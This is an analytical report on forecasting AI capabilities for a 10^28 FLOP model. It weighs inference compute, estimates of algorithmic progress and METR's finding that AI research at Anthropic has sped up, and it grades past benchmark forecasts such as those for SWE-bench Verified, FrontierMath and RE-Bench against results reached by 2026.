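A model's score also depends on how much it writes before it answers. Ord drew the typical slope on an October 2025 chart of OpenAI's reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. Within each family of models, the score rose at about the rate needed to go from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute. In terms of odds, that is from 1:4 to 4:1, so each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by four:

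| Inference compute per problem | 1x | 10x | 100x | 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

The last value assumes the S-curve continues, but some models level off below 80%. The curve can be much flatter on tasks where longer reasoning doesn't help.

Longer reasoning also explains much of what RL appears to add. Ord compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making productive use of about 30 times as many tokens.

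A forecast that a 10^28 FLOP model will score 50% on some test is therefore incomplete unless it states how much inference compute the model gets. On the curve above, the same model would score 20% with a tenth of the inference compute and 80% with ten times as much. By the conversion Ord uses, even a 10^26 FLOP model would match the 10^28 FLOP model if given 1,000 times the inference compute, at least on problems where longer reasoning keeps helping.

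The budget needed for a given score also falls over time. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December, according to Epoch AI. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3. Epoch puts the general trend at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. A forecast should therefore give the budget in tokens or dollars per task, since "high reasoning effort" means something different for each model.

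A model with 5 trillion active parameters uses about 10^19 FLOP to generate a million tokens. That would take nearly three hours on one Blackwell GPU running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. It usually takes longer, because chips are less efficient when generating text than in training. Using a thousand times as much compute on a single problem would take about 2,800 GPU-hours. A company might pay for that to settle an important research question, but not to answer routine emails.

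## How much of past progress came from compute?

Compute probably accounts for more than half of the improvement in language models' predictions up to 2023, and better methods for most of the rest. Estimates of how fast methods improve are very uncertain. A common estimate is that they cut the compute needed for a given performance by 3x a year, while a later study estimates 6x, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The two causes are hard to separate because developers increased compute, improved methods, gathered better data and hired researchers at the same time. AI systems may now also be speeding up the search for better methods. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025.

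### Why a trend line can't separate the causes

Suppose a forecaster has the scores of the best models of recent years on some index of capability. The obvious way to find out what compute contributed is to fit

score = a + b × log10 C + c × t

where C is training compute and t is the date in years. The coefficient b is the number of points gained from ten times the compute, and c is the number gained each year from everything else. But the compute of the largest runs has grown about 5x a year, so log10 C also rises steadily, by 0.7 a year. Substituting this into the formula gives

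score = constant + (0.7b + c) × t

The scores determine only the sum 0.7b + c. If the index rises 14 points a year, compute could account for all of the rise (b = 20, c = 0), half of it (b = 10, c = 7) or none of it (b = 0, c = 14), and all three versions fit the scores equally well. The table shows what each version predicts for a 10^28 FLOP model, compared with a model trained on 5×10^26 FLOP, a twentieth as much.

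| When the 10^28 run happens | Compute does everything | Compute does half | Compute does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend, after 1.9 years | +26 points | +26 points | +26 points |
| Late, after 3 years | +26 points | +34 points | +42 points |
| Immediately, with today's methods | +26 points | +13 points | 0 points |

As long as compute keeps growing at the old rate, the forecaster doesn't need to know which version is right. The versions give different forecasts if that rate changes, and they differ most on what extra compute would do by itself.

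Real models don't lie exactly on a line, so the regression gives an answer, but it is imprecise. If the correlation between date and log compute is 0.98, the standard errors of b and c are 1/√(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 5 times as large as they would be with no correlation. The result depends on the few models that used unusually much or little compute for their date, and those models may be unusual in other ways. For example, GPT-4.5 would pull down the estimate of b because it used a lot of compute but didn't reason at length.

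Claude Mythos Preview could have the opposite effect if its compute was above the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that later models could then return to a slower pace.

### Effective compute and the estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. If this year's methods need a tenth of the compute that 2023's methods needed, a 10^25 FLOP training run today matches a 10^26 FLOP run in 2023. Today's run then has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, which is its physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since the reference year, 2023.

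The figure of 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They then added time to the Chinchilla formula for the loss:

- N_eff = N × e^(n × years) and D_eff = D × e^(d × years), where n and d are the rates at which methods make better use of parameters and tokens.
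- N_eff and D_eff replace N and D in the formula, so a newer model reaches the same loss with fewer of each.
- Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d for a fixed physical budget.

In their preferred version, better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is growth of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). Pooling their ten best-fitting versions gave a similar median but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6x to 256x a year.

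This sample is better than a list of record-setting models because it includes large and small models from the same period. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of better methods and larger models are still hard to separate, because researchers have tended to introduce them together.

They also extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated that better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while physical compute grew by a factor of about a million. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied 58% of the total. They then calculated how much each factor reduced the model's prediction error, averaging over the different orders in which the factors could be added. By this measure, scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. It accounted for 93% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

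These results cover only pre-training, so they leave out reasoning and other gains from post-training. They also count better data as better methods. The 22,000x saving comes from compounding a yearly rate over nine years. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a saving that large, or even one of 10,000x, anywhere in the dataset.

A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used test scores instead of loss. Its statistical model places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare AI models that never took the same test. The study estimates algorithmic progress at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. This estimate should be higher than the one based on loss, since test scores also reflect post-training. The width of the range matters more, because the lower end would mean that methods didn't improve at all.

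A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This catch-up progress is helped by advantages that the first developer lacked, since those who follow know that the goal is achievable and can train on text written by stronger models. A 10^28 FLOP model would probably be at the frontier, with no stronger model to learn from, so this range is likely too high for it.

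### Gains that depend on the size of the run

A better method often saves a different proportion of compute in a large run than in a small one, but all these estimates assume the proportion is the same. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which using a mixture of experts is equivalent to having 1.1x the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25 FLOP.

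The effect follows from scaling laws with different exponents. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with an old method and as C^(−q) with a new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match a run of size C with the new method. The saving, measured as the ratio of the two amounts of compute, therefore grows as C^(q/p − 1). If q is 1.4 times p, the saving grows 2.5x with every tenfold increase in compute.

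*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measured how much compute better algorithms save by comparing modern transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. At the performance of a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested gave a combined saving of only 7.9x. At 10^16 FLOP, the combined saving could be 20x, which is still less than the gain from better hardware over the same period.

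The difference in scale could explain why these figures are so far below the 22,000x of Ho and colleagues. Going from 7.9x to 20x means the saving grows 2.5x for each tenfold increase in compute. If that continued up to GPT-3's compute, about 3×10^23 FLOP, the saving would be about 20,000x. This extrapolation covers more than seven orders of magnitude and starts from two rough numbers, so it proves nothing, but it illustrates how the same inventions could save 8x at one researcher's scale and 20,000x at another's.

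A single yearly rate is then misleading, because part of measured algorithmic progress comes from growing compute. At the same 2.5x for each tenfold increase in compute, the savings from existing inventions would grow 1.9x a year if compute grew 5x a year, even with no new inventions. If measured progress were 3x a year, new ideas would account for only the remaining 1.6x. The 1.9x would also disappear if compute stopped growing.

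Progress may also be less steady than a yearly rate implies. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to the better split between parameters and tokens that DeepMind found with Chinchilla. Both discoveries predate GPT-4, so a forecast that starts from GPT-4 can't assume the same gains again. Ho and colleagues estimated a much smaller gain from the transformer, about 7x, or 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and found no clear slowdown after it appeared.

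Scale-dependence distorts some estimates more than others, depending on how they are made. Davidson thinks AI companies probably compare new methods with recent ones every few months, at close to their current scale. If so, their estimates are only slightly too high. Comparing the newest methods with those from ten years ago at today's scale would exaggerate progress much more.

### What the uncertainty does to a forecast for 10^28 FLOP

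A 10^28 FLOP run in early 2028, five years after GPT-4's release, would use about 500 times as much physical compute as GPT-4. Multiplying that by the efficiency gain from five years of algorithmic progress gives the run's effective compute relative to GPT-4.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Basis | Gain over five years | Effective compute, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | low end of the 2025 estimate | 1 | 500 |
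| 1.8x | low end of the 2024 estimate | 18 | 9,000 |
| 3x | 2024 estimate, rounded | 243 | 120,000 |
| 6x | 2025 estimate | 7,776 | 3.9 million |
| 50x | high end of the 2025 estimate | 310 million | 160 billion |

The two central estimates differ by a factor of 32, more than the 20-fold difference in physical compute between Grok 4 and a 10^28 FLOP run.

This gap affects the forecast less if the forecaster uses the same rate of algorithmic progress for the past and the future. For the index that rises 14 points a year while physical compute grows 5x, a 3x yearly improvement in methods means that effective compute grows 15x a year and each tenfold increase is worth 11.9 points. If methods improve 6x a year instead, effective compute grows 30x and a tenfold increase is worth only 9.5 points. The 10^28 FLOP model is forecast to score 60 points above GPT-4 at the slower rate and 62 at the faster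 one. These results are close because faster algorithmic progress is offset by a smaller benefit from each tenfold increase in effective compute.

The error becomes serious when someone takes the two numbers from different studies. Combining 6x a year with 11.9 points per tenfold increase gives 78 points, 18 more than the consistent forecast at 3x. A published forecast in effective compute is hard to use unless it specifies both the assumed rate and the data used to estimate the points per tenfold increase.

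### If compute growth slows down

Even a perfect estimate of past algorithmic progress wouldn't show how methods would improve with less compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore treats algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute. The paper applies this assumption to METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

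Their argument can be simplified to three lines, where H is the time horizon, A is the quality of the methods, and p, q and k are constants:

- log H = p × log C + q × log A
- log A = k × log C, because growing compute pays for the experiments that improve the methods.
- Therefore log H = (p + qk) × log C.

The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2.2x a year, half as fast on that scale, a horizon that had been doubling every four months would take eight months to double. Whitfill and colleagues applied their full model to OpenAI's projection of its compute and found that AI models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

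The seven years depend on the second line, for which Whitfill and colleagues have only limited experimental evidence. Compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so a model in which methods improve independently of compute would fit that history just as well. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI systems cannot keep accelerating progress by improving software while compute stays fixed.

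We can only tell these models apart if one of the causes speeds up or slows down while the other doesn't, which may have happened at Anthropic in 2026.

### What developers report about AI doing research

AI companies' own figures suggest that AI has changed how their researchers work, but most of these figures measure activity rather than progress. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these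 figures.

Writing code is only part of research, so producing eight times as much code increases research output by less than eight times. If code counts for a third of a researcher's output in a standard production function, and everything else stays the same, the gain is 8^(1/3), or 2x. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a similar result, estimating a gain from coding agents of more than 2x with each of several economic models. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

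Surveys have their own weaknesses. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI tools had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to suspect that even the value estimates are too high.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines Anthropic's own figure for the productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour without AI. The author thought this very unlikely. Even if researchers were four times more productive, progress would speed up by less than that because their experiments would still have to wait for chips.

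### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was not paid, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

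METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

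The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, the proportionality between compute growth and capability growth in Whitfill and colleagues' model doesn't hold for Anthropic over this period, at least for training compute.

The headline figure for the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyses the data, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7x Anthropic gave in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement,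 and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

A rough calculation also suggests that the index overstates how much methods improved. Suppose that training compute grew 5x a year throughout, that methods used to improve 3x a year, and that the index rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute would then have grown 15x a year before the speedup. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 15², or 225x, a year, so methods would have to improve 45x a year. For the index to rise 1.4 times as fast, they would have to improve 9x a year. An increase from 3x to 45x within about a year is hard to believe. More likely, some recent changes, such as more reinforcement learning on tasks like those in the benchmarks, raised scores more than the same gain in pre-training efficiency would have.

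### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. It bases the guess partly on interviews and surveys, including informal polls in which employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

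Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. That R&D compute is separate from the compute of a final training run, so it can grow faster even if training compute doesn't. One model he uses is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

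Labour includes work by people and AI systems. To double the rate of progress on its own, labour would have to grow by 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5x. If R&D compute grew at the same rate as labour, each would only have to double, and labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI. Compute would then matter more to progress than a comparison of training runs suggests, because much of it goes into experiments that aren't counted in any model's training total.

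Another explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments, that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed around the time it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had one such acceleration, and nobody credited OpenAI's to AI agents, which were much weaker then.

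This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4x for all developers combined. METR partly accepts the explanation: it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and it credits AI mainly for the current pace. A one-time gain from reasoning would fade, while a gain from AI-assisted research could keep growing. *Time Horizon* data can't yet settle the matter either. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from before METR's assessment, estimates that horizons are growing about 10x a year, compared with 3x before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a large share of compute.

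Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

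### Could the acceleration continue until a 10^28 FLOP run?

METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new methods would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the question into three steps. Better models have to provide more research labour, the labour has to increase total research effort, and the effort has to produce better models. He sees strong new evidence for the first step. For the second, he argues that doubling the pace through labour shows that a lack of compute for experiments had not already made extra labour useless. Compute could still become the limit later, particularly if many new methods help only in larger runs. His argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right, since Anthropic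 would then have needed more R&D compute to reach the current pace.

If Anthropic kept up twice its earlier pace from October 2025 to March 2028, it would make nearly five years' worth of progress in under two and a half. A forecast for a 10^28 FLOP model would then depend heavily on when the model was released. Delaying the run by a year would give the developer as much progress as two years at the earlier pace, some of it from methods that the original run could not have used.

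## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Forecasts of benchmark scores made since 2022 have more often been too low than too high. One statistical forecast for the start of 2026 was 6 percentage points too high on a software test and 16 too low on a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI projected in September 2025 that models could solve the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as early as 2027, but GPT-6 Astra solved its hardest tier in September 2026. In late 2025 an expert panel forecast the score that models would reach on hard programming problems by 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached the panel's median forecast soon after the survey closed. This record is short and covers only a few benchmarks, two of which turned out to contain many faulty problems.

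### What makes a check fair

A forecast counts here only if someone wrote it down with a number or a date before the result was known, which rules out many popular examples. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, argues that extending the 2020 trend in training compute would have predicted the largest run of 2024 fairly well. This backtest is useful, but anyone running it already knew the result and could choose which trend to extend.

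The test also has to stay the same. OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that a July 2025 update changed most of the tasks, a tenth of the instructions changed again later, and a tenth of the tasks use live web data. OSWorld predictions made at the start of 2025 were therefore for a different test.

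The third condition is that the tests allow the same tools and the same amount of inference compute. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of about 25% for o3, but Epoch's runs reached 18.7%. Long series of scores often mix developers' results with independent ones. For example, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) records milestones from 2018 to 2026 as each source first reported them, and takes some of its scores for 2026 models from an independent tester, Vals AI.

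Finally, nobody should refit the forecast afterwards, because a revised forecast is a new forecast with a shorter horizon and needs its own grade. For example, the o3 announcement raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the score that models eventually reached, and afterwards it was about 10% too high.

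### A statistical forecast for the start of 2026

Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how well the best AI agents would do on three tests about a year later:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. The agent has to change the code so that it passes a set of automatic tests.
- Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.
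- RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

The team compared six ways of predicting a model's benchmark score, each using either training compute or the model's release date. Two fit an S-curve directly to the scores. The other four have two steps, like Ruan and colleagues' method. They use a straight line to predict general capability, then an S-curve to convert that into a score. They measure capability by either the main component of a model's scores on several benchmarks or its Elo rating, which is based on people choosing between two models' answers. A 100-point Elo gap means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about 64% of the time.

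The two steps together give another S-curve, the same shape as the direct route. But the two-step route let a forecaster fit the straight line to far more models, because by early 2025 many models had an Elo rating and few had scores on the agent tests.

All six routes follow the frontier, meaning the best model at a given date or amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues had predicted from compute within one model family. Pimpale and colleagues decided against this because it leaves out improvements in methods between families and would predict scores that are too low.

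They backtested the routes on 38 models from a public leaderboard. Among the direct routes, neither compute nor release date was consistently better. Among the two-step routes, release date did better, and they chose the one that goes from date to Elo rating to score. The leaderboard's tests don't involve agents, so the backtest supports the agent forecasts only indirectly.

For two of the tests, the table gives separate forecasts for a simple setup and for a setup with carefully chosen tools, prompts and supporting software. The scores reached are those Epoch used to grade forecasts for the end of 2025.

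| Test | Forecast, simple setup | Forecast, best setup | Best score reached | Error of the higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (single forecast) | | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Verified, 55% and 85%, which would reduce the error to 4 points. The record scores come from developers who were trying to score well, so they can be fairly compared only with the forecasts for the best setup.

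The RE-Bench error is the most serious because it changes the conclusion. The forecast score of 0.73 would have put agents behind the human baseline, but they were ahead of it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on only five of the seven tasks, but even if it had made no progress on the other two, its average would have been 5 × 1.13 ÷ 7 = 0.81, still above the forecast. Epoch adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

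Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out recent gains from inference compute and might be too conservative. That omission could plausibly explain the two low forecasts, since reasoning models spread quickly during 2025, but it doesn't explain why the same method's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

### When the test itself is wrong

Part of the explanation may be faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, the 27.6% that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score 83.6%, below the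 forecast of 87%.

Epoch had considered this explanation before the audit and doubted it, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. It also found that 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models it had run. If that figure and the count of 82 faulty problems are both right, models had passed at least 17 of the faulty ones. A model can pass a faulty test if it happens to write the particular solution that the test accepts.

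The model may also have been trained on that solution. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores, while faulty tests lower them. Nobody knows the net effect, so both the 80.9% and the 6-point error are uncertain. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. That conclusion alone would warrant some suspicion because OpenAI competes on the benchmark, but Epoch also rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

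FrontierMath had a similar flaw. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%, but these errors made the score a poor measure of mathematical ability.

These flaws are as large as the errors the checks are meant to detect. On SWE-bench Verified, they could lower a fitted curve's ceiling by more than 15 points.

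### Epoch's projected dates

Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, which projects when models will solve various benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch collected the scores of models that were probably the best when released, rescaled them so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, and fitted an S-curve to the results over time. The curves don't use training compute, though the report argues that compute is the main driver of progress.

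| Benchmark | Projected to be solved | What happened by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2026 | 80.9% on the Verified version at the end of 2025, then the audit |
| RE-Bench | 2027 | 1.13 at the end of 2025, on five of seven tasks |
| FrontierMath | as early as 2027 | hardest tier solved in September 2026, on the corrected version |
| PoseBusters (how small molecules bind to proteins) | in the next few years | not yet due |
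| ProtocolQA (open-ended questions about laboratory methods) | by 2030, very uncertain | not yet due |

The clearest result is from FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which has 43 problems, and then solved the last problem that no model had solved.

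The corrections can't account for much of this rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to less than 9% on the rest. Tier 4 is harder than the main benchmark and separate from it, so this isn't an exact test of the projection. But if models solved the hardest problems in 2026, the projected date of "as early as 2027" was too late.

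The SWE-bench date is harder to grade. Developers kept reporting scores after the audit, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* lists results for four models in July 2026. A score well above 83.6% would mean that a model had passed many tests that reject correct solutions, possibly because it had seen the answers. Such a score would no longer show that the model had solved the benchmark in the sense Epoch meant.

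The projected date also depends heavily on the starting point. At the end of 2024 the best SWE-bench Verified score was 55%, or 71.7% counting o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through 55% and the 80.9% reached a year later, gets to 90% in August 2026. The same kind of curve starting from 71.7% gets to 90% in June 2027.

Epoch had to guess the highest possible score on RE-Bench. It chose 1.5 and said the choice made little difference because models were still far below it. That was reasonable in 2025, but the choice matters more as scores rise. If the maximum is 1.5, an S-curve through scores of 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later reaches 95% of the maximum in March 2027. If the maximum is 1.82, the average of the limits given for the seven tasks, the curve doesn't reach 95% until early 2028.

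The method also gives no date for tasks on which models have yet to improve. Epoch gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without human help, which it called plausible before 2030. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the rest could contain errors, and mathematicians need time to judge how important the results are. If even a few of the results hold up, the S-curves failed to predict a change that is larger than any they predicted.

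### How experts and other forecasters did

Forecasts made by human judgement are a useful baseline, since a formula that can't beat them adds little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which a panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems that its makers keep updating. When the benchmark first appeared, the best model without outside tools solved none of the hard problems.

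The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute will count the best score on any set, so the result for 2026 will be at least 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030.

The result is less surprising than it looks. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set has only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. The experts therefore expected an improvement from one problem to about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and the chance that some model does so on some set is higher. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but we can't tell by how much from five solved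 problems.

An earlier tournament with more questions had a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and that 38 of their questions had answers by mid-2025. The participants included experts in a field and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. On AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models did much better than expected on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, despite their good record in other fields.

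Forecasters in the survey that Epoch reviewed did better. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited the 421 participants mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Participants could also give an 80% interval.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Score reached | 80% intervals containing it |
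|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 with o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

Averaged over the five tests, the intervals contained the result 81% of the time, almost exactly the intended rate. But only about a third of the participants gave valid intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

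The survey's median forecast was far more accurate than Pimpale and colleagues' formula on RE-Bench, but it made similar errors on the other two tests that both covered. Many participants knew about o3 and could allow for reasoning models, which the formula could not. Participants who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so strong beliefs about fast progress don't explain the survey's success.

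Epoch read the reasons some participants gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that many hadn't extended the existing trend and simply thought the test looked hard. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters sensibly expected developers to train specifically for the test and scores to climb quickly towards 90%, but their forecast was 7 points too high.

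### Did averages do better than single tests?

The survey has four tests scored in percent, enough for a rough comparison. The median forecasts missed by 7, 20, 13 and 1 percentage points, or about 10 on average. The four forecasts averaged 62.5% and the four results averaged 69.1%, a difference of 6.6 points.

Averaging the four tests reduced the forecast error by only about a third. Independent errors of this size would have shrunk by about half, but most of these errors were in the same direction. Averaging can't remove a shared mistake such as underestimating reasoning models, and forecasters of a 10^28 FLOP model would probably share a mistake about the next new method.

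SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the forecasts from both the formula and the survey were clearly too high. It is also the one whose faulty tests held scores down. On the other benchmarks, the forecasts graded here were close or too low.

Forecasts of real-world effects were further off than forecasts of test scores. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the participants' 80% intervals included it. Participants had received an outdated starting figure, but Epoch calculates that even from the correct one, growth of 3x a year would have given only $19.2 billion.

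### Trends over time or trends over compute?

Forecasts based on release dates have a better record so far than those based on compute, but mainly because compute has hardly been tested. Every S-curve in *AI in 2030* uses time, as does the route that Pimpale and colleagues chose for their 2026 forecasts. Only their backtest compares the two inputs side by side. Release date did better in the two-step routes, and neither input was clearly better in the direct routes. Owen's earlier backtests used compute, but only on models that already existed.

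A forecast based on dates has an advantage over one based on compute alone because it takes in everything that improves over time, including methods and data. Epoch finds that training compute accounts for 45% of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with the rest due to other causes and chance.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project checked its own forecasts from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its best guess was that no single training run had yet used more compute than GPT-4.5, but it called its uncertainty extremely wide. A forecaster who predicts a score from compute can therefore be wrong about the compute, the score or both, and outsiders often can't tell which.

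Forecasts based on dates would lose their advantage if compute growth changed, because they predict the same score for mid-2028 whether or not anyone has trained a 10^28 FLOP model by then.

### The forecasts nobody sees

People publish and remember successful forecasts, such as OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, more often than failed ones. The public record of developers' forecasts is therefore probably better than the full record.

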